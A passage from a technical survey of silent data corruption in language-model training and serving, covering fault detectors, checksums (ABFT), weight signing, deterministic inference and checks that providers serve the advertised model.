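Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the backward pass did far more harm than those in the forward pass, because they corrupt the gradient directly. The gradient's length was normally about 2, but faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

Training software commonly limits the damage through gradient clipping. If the gradient is longer than a set threshold, the software shortens it to that threshold by multiplying it by the threshold divided by its length. If a fault makes the length infinite, this factor becomes zero, so the software discards the whole gradient and the optimiser continues in the direction of earlier steps. Altenbernd and colleagues did not test jobs spread over many GPUs, but they expect that one faulty chip could make the software discard the work of all the others for that step.

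Their detector measures the size of the weight update after the optimiser has processed the gradient. It flags a step if

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG),

where ΔR is the change in update size since the previous step, μ is the average such change early in training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient's length, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05, a rise of 4 in the gradient's length means that ΔR must exceed 10μ to trigger an alarm. If the length rises by 100, anything above 2μ is enough. The software then recomputes the flagged step.

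Altenbernd and colleagues tested this on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. About every 100 training steps, they injected a fault that lasted one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the loss of the smallest model was 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. The faults had set the model back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With detection and recomputation, its loss returned to 3.50, and the two larger models also recovered fully. Detection slowed training by about 1% and caused no false alarms in fault-free runs.

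This was a favourable test, because the faults hit the two operations where they had the most visible effect, and the injection was off during recomputation. A real defect might corrupt the repeated step too. The detector also misses faults that do not make the update size jump, although the weights drifted in every run with injected faults, including those with a normal loss.

### Faults that barely disturb the loss

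Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, looked for faults that do lasting damage without an obvious jump in the loss, and found them in the attention layers. For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It combines one token's query with another token's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to add up the values. The queries and keys therefore determine how much of the information in each token's value reaches the output.

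Xia and colleagues trained two small language models, corrupting one component at a time in 1% of training steps. Each time, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They compared the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end with the differences between repeated fault-free runs.

Faults in the values and feed-forward blocks caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but normalisation and later fault-free steps gradually reduced the effect. Faults in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but the largest final deviations. Softmax turned the corrupted scores into attention weights of normal size, so the results looked plausible even though the model was combining information from the wrong tokens. The optimiser then updated the model's parameters based on those results.

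This seems to conflict with Altenbernd and colleagues' finding that faults in the forward pass do little lasting harm. The results may differ partly because Xia and colleagues corrupted many numbers at once, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit position in a single small part of the GPU. It is unclear which kind of corruption is closer to a real defect.

TrainSDC, the system Xia and colleagues built in response, has three parts:

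- **Query and key recomputation.** The software computes all queries and keys twice, reduces each result to a 128-bit fingerprint and compares the fingerprints.
- **Residual gain guard.** Each block adds its output to a running list of activations. The guard measures how much this changes the size of the list and compares the change with the median on the other GPUs, which use the same weights on different data. An unusually large difference triggers an alarm.
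- **Exponent scaling.** Before the backward pass, the software multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor. It divides the factor out again before the weights change.

Exponent scaling makes a bit flip more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it, but doesn't detect the flip. For a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, the exponent bits are 01101011, and flipping the bit worth 16 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the bits are 01111010, so the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536. Shrinking a gradient this much does much less harm than enlarging it. Scaling doesn't help with the highest exponent bit, which remains 0 as long as the scaled gradient is below 2.

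Xia and colleagues tested the system while training two models from scratch, with a fault in nearly every step. If either of the two detectors raised an alarm, the software repeated the step without the fault. The detection rates below are for faults in the forward pass:

| | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, 10 corrupted numbers per fault | 43% | 41% |
| Detected, 1,000 corrupted numbers | 84% | 69% |
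| Detected, 100,000 corrupted numbers | 86% | 78% |
| Detected overall | 71% | 63% |
| False alarms in 814 clean steps | 1 | 0 |
| Extra running time | 1.65% | 6.76% |

Recomputation caught every fault in the queries and keys. Of the faults the system missed, 29% were in the attention scores or the softmax weights computed from them. The software calculates both after it compares the fingerprints.

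Despite the missed faults, the protected models ended up very close to the fault-free ones. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, their final loss was about 0.0006 higher than without faults, while unprotected training broke down. When each fault corrupted only 10 numbers, exponent scaling alone prevented most of the increase in loss, which suggests that faults in the backward pass had caused most of that increase.

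The main weakness of these results is that Xia and colleagues consider only brief faults that do not affect both computations in the same way. A permanently defective multiplier could return the same wrong query twice, and the fingerprints would match. Running all of the training twice, on separate hardware, would avoid this but take much more computation.

### Damage that remains in the weights

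Permanent defects are the subject of Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*. They simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, recorded the resulting error patterns and replayed these in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The results for the smaller model show a trade-off between crashes and hidden damage:

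| Number format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, five for the exponent) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, eight for the exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs crashed the most, but almost none finished with a changed model. A crash wastes computing time, but engineers know about it. Runs that tolerated the corruption better were also more likely to finish with a worse model. A standard safeguard checks the loss for NaN or infinity and skips the step if it finds either. It prevented many crashes but cannot detect a wrong but finite number.

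In some of the runs, the weights drifted away from those of a normal run, but the loss looked the same. Models from such runs scored lower than fault-free models on two language tests that Tyagi and colleagues gave them. Chance could explain part of this difference, since Ma and colleagues found that shuffling the training data changes a model's answers about as much as most faulty servers do. But the masking that makes neural networks robust to faults also removes the warning signs that would lead an engineer to look for one.

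After training, the damage is even harder to trace to hardware. There is no single correct set of weights, so an engineer cannot tell by inspecting a finished model whether it differs from another because of a defective chip or a different shuffle of the data. Repeating the faulty step on a healthy machine would reveal the fault, but this requires the same data and the weights from just before the step, and engineers rarely keep the weights from every step of a long run. Once they deploy the damaged model, the fault has become a model error that no later hardware check can reveal.

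## Can checksums detect a wrong model output?

A checksum is a small value computed from a larger set of data. If the data changes, a recomputed checksum almost always differs from the original. Engineers use one kind of checksum to detect changes in a model's stored weights and another to detect errors in the arithmetic that uses them.

### Hashes of stored weights

Developers store a trained model in files that people copy many times before running the model. A cryptographic hash shows whether a copy still matches the original. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different number.

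*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for hashing and signing models. The developer lists the hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and that no file has changed since. Google (2025), which helped build the signing software, recommends checking the signature when someone uploads the model to a repository, when a team selects it for an application, and when another training run starts from it.

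A valid signature proves only that the files are the ones the developer signed. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue just before it publishes them. If a defective GPU had corrupted the weights during training, the signature would cover the corrupted weights. Google therefore limits its guarantee to cases where the training infrastructure is trustworthy. For the first Epic Sepsis Model, matching hashes would have confirmed only that every hospital had the same inaccurate model.

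A hash check also can't detect errors that occur afterwards. The server copies the weights from the file into the chip's memory and multiplies them by other numbers, and a fault at either stage leaves the file unchanged. The server can't check the multiplication by hashing its result either, because it can't work out the expected hash from the hashes of the numbers it multiplied. To check arithmetic, engineers need a checksum that they can carry through the calculation.

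### Sums that survive multiplication

*Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) presents a method (ABFT) for protecting large calculations without using two or three copies of the hardware. The method adds row and column sums to the matrices. People had long used such sums to check calculations by hand.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. In a neural network, matrix A might hold the activations, with one row for each token, and matrix B the weights of a layer. To get the entry in row i and column j of the product C, the chip multiplies row i of A by column j of B, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

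C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj

Adding up all the entries in column j of C gives

Σ_i C_ij = Σ_i Σ_k A_ik B_kj = Σ_k (Σ_i A_ik) B_kj

The expression in brackets is a column sum of A. The column sums of C must therefore equal the row vector of A's column sums multiplied by B, which the software can calculate without using C.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product, with its sums, is:

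| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, as in the table. The same works for rows. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93.

If a faulty chip turns the 22 into 30, column 2 adds up to 80 instead of 72, and row 1 adds up to 49 instead of 41. The wrong entry must be where that row and column meet. Both sums are too high by 8, so the software can subtract 8 and restore the 22 without repeating the multiplication.

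The checks miss errors that cancel out. If a fault adds 8 to the 19 and the 50 and subtracts 8 from the 22 and the 43, every row and column sum stays the same. Huang and Abraham proved that errors can pass both checks only if they change at least four numbers, counting the checksums.

The column check needs little extra arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications, and multiplying the column sums of A by B takes only n² more. With n = 4,096, this adds about 0.02%. Measured overheads are much higher, partly because the software also has to read the matrices and add up their entries. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) reports an average overhead of 12% on one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, compared with more than 200% for duplicating the computation.

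### When the input is already wrong

The column check does not detect an error that is already in the matrices before the multiplication. Suppose a memory fault changes the weight 8 in B to 9. The product then has rows (19, 24) and (43, 54), and its column sums are 62 and 78. Multiplying the column sums of A by the corrupted B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 9 = 78. The sums agree because both calculations used the wrong weight.

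Row sums of B can reveal this error if the software computed and stored them while the weights were still correct. Based on the stored sums, 11 and 15, the row sums of the product should be 41 and 93. They are actually 43 and 97, so the check detects the error.

But suppose training produced the 9, and 8 would have given better decisions. The software would then have stored 16 as the sum of that row, and every later check would pass. A row checksum can detect a weight that changed after the software stored the sum, but not one that was already wrong.

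### Rounding hides small faults

With whole numbers, the two sums must match exactly. Huang and Abraham let the checksums wrap around when they exceed the largest number the computer can store, as a clock does after twelve, and the comparison still works.

Neural networks mostly compute with rounded numbers, so two sums that should match can differ even without a fault. Suppose two entries in a column of C should both be 257. The bfloat16 format stores each as 256, and they add up to 512. If the software computes the expected sum in a more precise format, it gets 514. It should therefore raise an alarm only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Huang and Abraham allowed a small tolerance and warned of false alarms, but they left the detailed analysis to others.

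A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms also hides small faults. According to Gao and colleagues, thresholds based on worst-case rounding are 10,000 to 100,000 times the differences that actually occur. Their method, V-ABFT, estimates how large the rounding difference could plausibly be for the particular matrices. It calculates an upper limit on the variance of the values in each row, (largest − mean) × (mean − smallest), and combines this with a relative rounding error that engineers measure beforehand on the same type of chip.

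V-ABFT raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration, but its thresholds for bfloat16 were 48 to 158 times the real rounding difference. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1, rounding made the sums differ by about 18, while the threshold was about 2,270. A typical entry in the product matrix is 256, the sum of 1,024 terms that average 0.25. A fault could set that entry to zero or multiply it by eight without triggering an alarm.

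Gao and colleagues also flipped single exponent bits. The detection rates below are for bfloat16 matrices whose values average almost zero:

| Flipped exponent bit | A: 128 × 1,024, B: 1,024 × 256 | Both matrices 4,096 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 | 0.01% | not reported |
| Worth 2 | 36.7% | not reported |
| Worth 4 | 73.5% | 0% |
| Worth 8 | 99.99% | 96.4% |
| Worth 16 or more | 100% | 100% |

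The check works best on errors in bits worth 8 or more. In training experiments by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, only errors in those bits did measurable damage. But smaller errors can make a model's weights drift, as they did on the faulty servers Ma and colleagues studied.

Engineers can lower the threshold by checking earlier. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers, add the products in 32 bits, and round the result to 16 bits at the end. Gao and colleagues calculate that a check before this rounding could detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. Engineers have to build this check into the kernel that performs the multiplication.

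### Checksums on servers known to be faulty

Most tests of ABFT use simulated faults. Ma and colleagues also tried it on the faulty servers in their training study. They added checksums to every layer that multiplies by a weight matrix, in both the forward and the backward pass of a model with eight layers. The software raised an alarm if the largest difference between the two sets of row sums was greater than

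k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

Here k is the number of products summed to give each entry, u is the relative rounding error of the number format, and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A.

The test used 32-bit arithmetic (float32) because the formula assumes that k × u is at most 0.01. With k = 4,096, the product is about 0.0005 in float32 but 32 in bfloat16. In bfloat16, the same check raised false alarms on healthy servers.

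In float32, the check raised frequent alarms on only one faulty server, Node 14, and few or none on the others. Node 14 had produced hardly any errors in the earlier bfloat16 test, while the check almost never flagged two servers that had produced many.

Ma and colleagues suggest several reasons. The errors may have been too rare or too small to exceed the threshold. On one of the worst servers, about 0.5% of the attention outputs were wrong, by up to 1,120 times the correct value. They estimate that even if all these errors fell in the same row, the row's sum would change only about fivefold, which was unlikely to trigger an alarm. The extra checksum work also left the chips less heavily loaded, and the faults seemed to occur more often under heavy load. Some errors may also have come from operations other than matrix multiplication.

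The threshold formula probably accounts for part of the result. If every entry in two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices is randomly 1 or −1, the float32 threshold is 8,192, but a typical entry of the product is only about 64 in size. A fault would have to change that entry by about 128 times its typical size to raise an alarm. However, the error counts for these servers come from bfloat16 runs, so it is unclear how many errors occurred in the float32 runs and how many of them the check missed.

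Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the computation may be the best way to detect such faults reliably. Lei and colleagues' monitoring system at ByteDance uses a checksum to decide what to repeat. The system uses the chips' more precise 32-bit sums, and when a checksum looks suspicious, it saves a small part of the inputs and outputs. The GPU repeats that part of the calculation when idle, and the system compares the two results bit by bit. A false alarm therefore uses a little computing time instead of stopping the training run.

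Checksums and the system's other detectors together slowed training by 0.86%. The system found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs, and after the company introduced it, other tests found only one further case. These figures cover all the detectors, so they don't show how many faults checksums alone would have caught.

Huawei's training framework, MindSpore, also uses checksums as a follow-up test. According to its documentation page *Feature Value Detection*, MindSpore first looks for abnormal gradients. If it finds several within a set time, it runs a checksum on each device's bfloat16 matrix multiplications to find the faulty device. Both checks are off by default.

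### A cheaper check

Another check tests only whether an output is too large to be possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of an entry of C is at most the length of the corresponding row of A times the length of the corresponding column of B, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In the example above, the row (1, 2) has length √5 ≈ 2.24 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so the limit for their entry is about 22.4. The value 22 is within the limit, but 30 exceeds it. Storing a separate limit for every entry takes a lot of memory, so a practical version uses one limit for the whole matrix, the length of the longest row of A times the length of the longest column of B. That limit is 5 × 10 = 50 here, so the wrong value 30 passes. A fault that makes an entry smaller would pass under either limit.

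Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared the single limit with V-ABFT in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*. They tested both methods on four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights as the models answered 1,000 questions from a collection of mathematical problems and 1,000 from a reading comprehension collection.

In each run, they flipped the same bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 outputs within a random 64 × 64 block of a random layer. The fault occurred while the model was processing the question or while it was writing the answer. They compared the answer with one from a fault-free run and counted any difference in the tokens as corruption, even if the new answer was equally good. They made 8,000 such runs for each combination of model, question set and detection method.

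Most faults did not change the answer. On average, the simple limit had 99% of V-ABFT's detection capability, and neither method raised a false alarm. The 99% is relative to V-ABFT and is not the share of faults detected. Both methods missed some faults that changed the answer, including flips in the lowest digits of a number. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the two performed alike because V-ABFT's thresholds may be as loose as the simple limit in these layers.

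The simple limit did much worse in Mixtral 8x7B, where it had 55% of V-ABFT's detection capability. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them to decide which ones process each token. Altenbernd and colleagues tested only the router. If two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, a fault that raises the second score to 2.1 changes their order, even though 2.1 is a plausible score. V-ABFT may do better here because the router has only eight outputs per token, which allows a tighter threshold.

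Comparing checksums slowed the models by about 6% to 13%. Comparing outputs with the simple limit slowed them by less than 5%, and the two larger models by almost nothing. When the models processed 64 requests at once, the difference nearly disappeared. These figures exclude the time to calculate the thresholds, which Altenbernd and colleagues measured separately. For recommendation models, *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021) reports that checksums detected more than 95% of errors with less than 26% overhead.

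Both methods also missed corruption that stayed in the model's key-value cache. This cache stores the keys and values that attention has computed for earlier tokens, so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. If a fault corrupts one of them and the check misses it, the model reuses the wrong number for each later token. The later multiplications are done correctly on that wrong number, so their checksums match, as they did when the weight 8 had already become 9. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned the cache off, fewer faults changed the answer without raising an alarm.

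### Protecting attention

Altenbernd and colleagues could not insert their checks directly into FlashAttention, a fast routine that computes attention in a single combined operation, so they left its matrix multiplications unprotected. This gap is significant because Xia and colleagues found that faults in the queries and keys caused the most lasting damage in training.

Attention is harder to protect because softmax comes between its matrix multiplications, and the exponentials in softmax do not preserve sums. For the scores 1 and 2, e¹ + e² is about 10.1, but e¹⁺² is about 20.1.

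In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore divide attention's six matrix multiplications into three sections, each with its own checksums. The first section computes the queries, the keys and their scores. The second computes the values and their weighted sums, and the third multiplies the result by another weight matrix. Within each section, the software carries the checksums from one multiplication to the next and checks them at the end.

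ATTNChecker, by Liang and colleagues, also adapts ABFT to handle infinities and NaNs. ABFT can locate an error with a second, weighted checksum, which multiplies the first entry by 1, the second by 2, and so on before summing. If the ordinary sum is off by 8 and the weighted sum by 16, the error is in position 16 / 8 = 2. If the wrong entry is infinite, both differences are infinite or undefined, so dividing them gives no position. ATTNChecker instead searches for the abnormal entry and reconstructs it from the checksum and the remaining entries.

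ATTNChecker was tested on BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, with faults introduced one at a time at about 5,000 positions in each matrix. It detected and corrected all of them, and slowed training by 7% on average. Recovering from a fault had up to 49 times less overhead than restoring a saved copy of the model.

But every injected error was an infinity, a NaN or an extremely large number. The damaging faults in Xia and colleagues' experiments produced attention weights that looked normal, and ATTNChecker's perfect score on extreme values does not show that it would catch those faults. Its checksum sections also do not cover softmax. If the chip computes softmax incorrectly, the software calculates the next section's checksum from the wrong weights, so the sums still agree.

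Newer methods use checksums inside the combined attention operation. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts them into a single attention kernel, where they cover the exponentials as well as the matrix multiplications. For steps that checksums do not cover, such as finding the largest score, it checks that values are within a plausible range. The average overhead was 13.9%. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) describes a method for specialised chips that predicts one checksum for the entire attention operation. The comparison with the Cauchy–Schwarz limit did not include FlashAttention, but these methods suggest that checksums can protect combined attention operations.

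### Correct sums and wrong decisions

Better coverage and tighter thresholds would help ABFT find more hardware faults, but not model errors, as the toy loan model shows. Suppose the bank scores two applicants together. One earns 40 thousand a year and owes 10 thousand, and the other earns 60 thousand and owes 5 thousand. Each applicant is a row of A, with an extra 1 for the constant term, and the weights 0.1, −0.2 and −1.5 form the only column of B. The column sums of A are 100, 15 and 2, so the two logits should add up to 100 × 0.1 − 15 × 0.2 − 2 × 1.5 = 4.

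The three faults from the earlier example have these effects:

| Cause | Logits | Actual sum | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.5 and 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hardware fault: the product 4.0 becomes 2.0 | −1.5 and 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Implementation fault: monthly instead of annual income | −3.17 and −2.0 | −5.17 | −5.17 |
| Model error: training set the debt weight to −0.3 | −0.5 and 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

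Only the hardware fault causes a checksum mismatch. A hash of the weights would match in every row, because the bank would have computed the hash after training.

ABFT can catch an implementation fault in the multiplication itself, such as a kernel that skips part of a matrix. It would not have caught the vLLM bug that limited Gemma 3's attention to nearby tokens, because the software multiplied correctly but left out tokens it should have included.

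The checksum rule behind ABFT holds for any two matrices, whatever their numbers represent. An untrained network with random weights would pass every checksum as long as the chip multiplied correctly.

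## Does running the same model twice expose a wrong answer?

Checksums work only for calculations that preserve sums, such as matrix multiplication. Engineers can check any calculation, including softmax, with dual execution, which means running it twice and comparing the results. This method assumes that correct runs always agree, so a mismatch means that something went wrong. It also assumes that two runs never produce the same wrong answer, so a match means that the answer is right. Neither assumption holds reliably for deployed language models.

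### Two runs detect an error, and three can correct it

Suppose the bank runs its loan model on two machines and gets logits of 0.5 and −1.5. One of the machines must be wrong, but the bank can't tell which. If a third machine gives 0.5, the bank can go with the majority and lend. Triple execution runs three copies every time and takes the majority result. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the probability that at least two fail is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about three in a million for p = 0.001.

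Redundant execution requires far more resources than the extra bits that protect stored data. Google's paper *Cores that don't count* estimates that detecting a faulty core's errors takes about twice the work, and suggests that automatic correction may need triple execution. Running a third copy only when the first two disagree reduces that work. Some car electronics duplicate the hardware permanently, with two cores executing the same instructions in lockstep.

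Running a program again on the same core can catch an intermittent fault, but a core with a permanent defect may return the same wrong result twice, so the second run must avoid the defective part. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes a case from Google's paper in which a core made a mistake in AES, a standard encryption method. Decrypting the data on the same core recovered the original because the errors cancelled out, but decrypting it on another machine produced gibberish.

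Switching to different software on the same machine doesn't solve this problem. Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, repeated a failing encryption test in Python, which uses a different cryptographic library, and got the same error. So the cause had to be something both libraries relied on, such as the operating system, the processor, or the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones).

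### Duplicating a training run at lower cost

Large training jobs commonly discard activations after the forward pass to save memory, then recompute them when the backward pass needs them. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this existing recomputation as the second run and compares its results with those of the first.

Other operations normally run only once. SpareTrain repeats many of them while the GPU would otherwise be idle, for example while it waits for data from another GPU. Their data has to stay in memory until they are repeated. When memory runs short, SpareTrain repeats the quickest operations immediately.

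Park and colleagues tested SpareTrain on three large language models, using up to 32 GPUs. Checking every operation this way added 3% to 14% overhead compared with unprotected training. In one configuration, unprotected training processed 122 tokens per second, SpareTrain 113, and plain duplication 92. Plain duplication didn't halve the speed, presumably because the GPUs didn't have to repeat their communication and waiting.

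Park and colleagues describe this as complete detection of silent data corruption, which seems too strong. The same GPU does both computations, so a permanent defect can produce two matching wrong results. TrainSDC's recomputation of queries and keys has the same weakness.

### Why two correct runs can disagree

SpareTrain can compare results exactly because the GPU repeats the same operation on the same numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains that a GPU normally produces identical bits each time it multiplies the same two matrices. The routines that run a language model generally don't let the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish affect the result, though many people had blamed that order for differences between runs.

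The main cause is the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using the service. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the routine may split each sum among several cores and add their partial results.

Splitting a sum across cores changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. In bfloat16, a single core that adds 256, 1 and 1 in that order gets 256, but if a second core adds the two ones first, the total is 258.

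Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, to zero. The software then always picks the token with the highest logit, so every answer should have been the same. Instead, the model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The two continuations presumably had almost equal logits, so a tiny rounding difference could change the output.

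When one token changes, the rest of the answer often changes too, because the model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared a server's answers to requests run one at a time with its answers to the same requests under normal load. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further run of matching tokens. Comparing whole answers word for word would therefore raise frequent false alarms.

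### What exact agreement costs

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the routines so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. For 1,000 short requests, a smaller model took 26 seconds on the normal server, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention routine.

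Developers soon built similar modes into the main open-source servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode can also slow down requests that don't need it. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups for the requests that need reproducible answers. If the results differ, it goes back to the last matching token.

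By late 2026, exact agreement between runs required much less extra time. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that servers switch between kernels depending on the batch. Detent fixes the choice of kernels in advance, based on the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. But the settings have to suit the traffic. In the worst case, long documents took about four times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for long documents.

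*CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and pads the batches so the kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

The deterministic modes don't always produce exact agreement, though. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, how the server split long prompts, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. It also compared the logits computed while a model generated an answer with those from running the finished answer through the model in one pass. With Llama 3.1 8B, most configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every test, and in the comparison between generation and the single pass, they matched on only 3 to 192 of 384 pairs.

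That last comparison matters for checking someone else's server, because rereading a finished answer is much faster than generating it again. Qin and colleagues built an inference engine, Vosti, whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also formally proved that it is deterministic, assuming the compiler and GPU work as specified. But this guarantee, like Detent's, covers only runs with the same model, hardware, software and settings.

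### Comparing answers within a tolerance

A customer checking a provider's answers often can't copy the provider's exact setup. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far each token departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced, allowing for normal rounding differences.

The main method, Token-DiFR, uses the way many servers pick tokens at random. The server draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. The random-number generator's starting value, called the seed, determines all the random numbers. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so only differences in the logits or the sampling procedure can lead them to different tokens.

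The checker feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through its own copy of the model in one pass. At each position, it calculates

score = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T g_c)

where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is its random number, T is the temperature, and c is the token the provider chose. The score is zero if the checker would have chosen the same token.

Suppose the checker's highest total is 6.02, for "Queens", and its total for "New" is 6.00. If the provider wrote "New", the score is the difference, 0.02, which could easily come from rounding. If the provider wrote a Thai character with a total of 1.00, the score is 5.02. The checker caps scores at a fixed maximum, then averages them over many tokens. It sets the alarm threshold using scores from runs on trusted machines.

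Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, using about a million tokens for most configurations. More than 98% of tokens matched between provider and checker. They then made deliberate changes, including quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The table gives the area under the curve for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

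| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit key-value cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.77 |

One token is almost no evidence of a change, because even the altered model usually chooses the same token as the original. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish 4-bit weights from normal ones almost perfectly. Keeping false alarms below 1% required about 1,000 tokens.

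The temperature change was hard to detect because correct runs on different types of GPU already varied. When the provider and the checker used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

Two implementations that engineers consider correct can differ by more than a change that a check is supposed to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, correct runs on Hugging Face Transformers differed from the vLLM reference by an average score of 0.06, while the version with 4-bit weights, running on vLLM, averaged 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the main baseline for this model and say that users must decide which differences they will accept. This complicates any check that uses a trusted implementation as its oracle, as EKKA does with Transformers.

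Token-DiFR is better at detecting lasting changes than at detecting a chip that corrupts one answer in a million, because one bad token hardly affects an average over thousands. An unusual token isn't proof of a fault either. Even in correct runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matching GPUs, the checker would have discarded about four tokens in 10,000 as too unlikely, probably because they were so close to the cutoff that rounding determines whether they are kept.

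A recurring fault is easier to find. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the two most likely tokens, regardless of their probabilities. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the bug could not be detected from the average score, but counting only the most extreme scores detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

Another check compares internal activations, which the provider compresses into short fingerprints and sends with the answer. This detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. But matching fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, which the provider could have produced some other way.

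### Checking providers from outside

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They set the temperature to zero, so they didn't need a shared seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the unaltered model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic's, Cerebras's and DeepInfra's answers differed more.

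Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template (the fixed text the software puts around a user's message), which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore means that a provider is running something different from the reference, but not that its answers are worse. A dishonest provider could also pass by using the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

Other methods compare distributions of answers. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The test needs no shared seed and no access to the provider's logits. In a related test by Zhu and colleagues, the checker generates about 100 answers of its own for each prompt and ranks the provider's answer among them.

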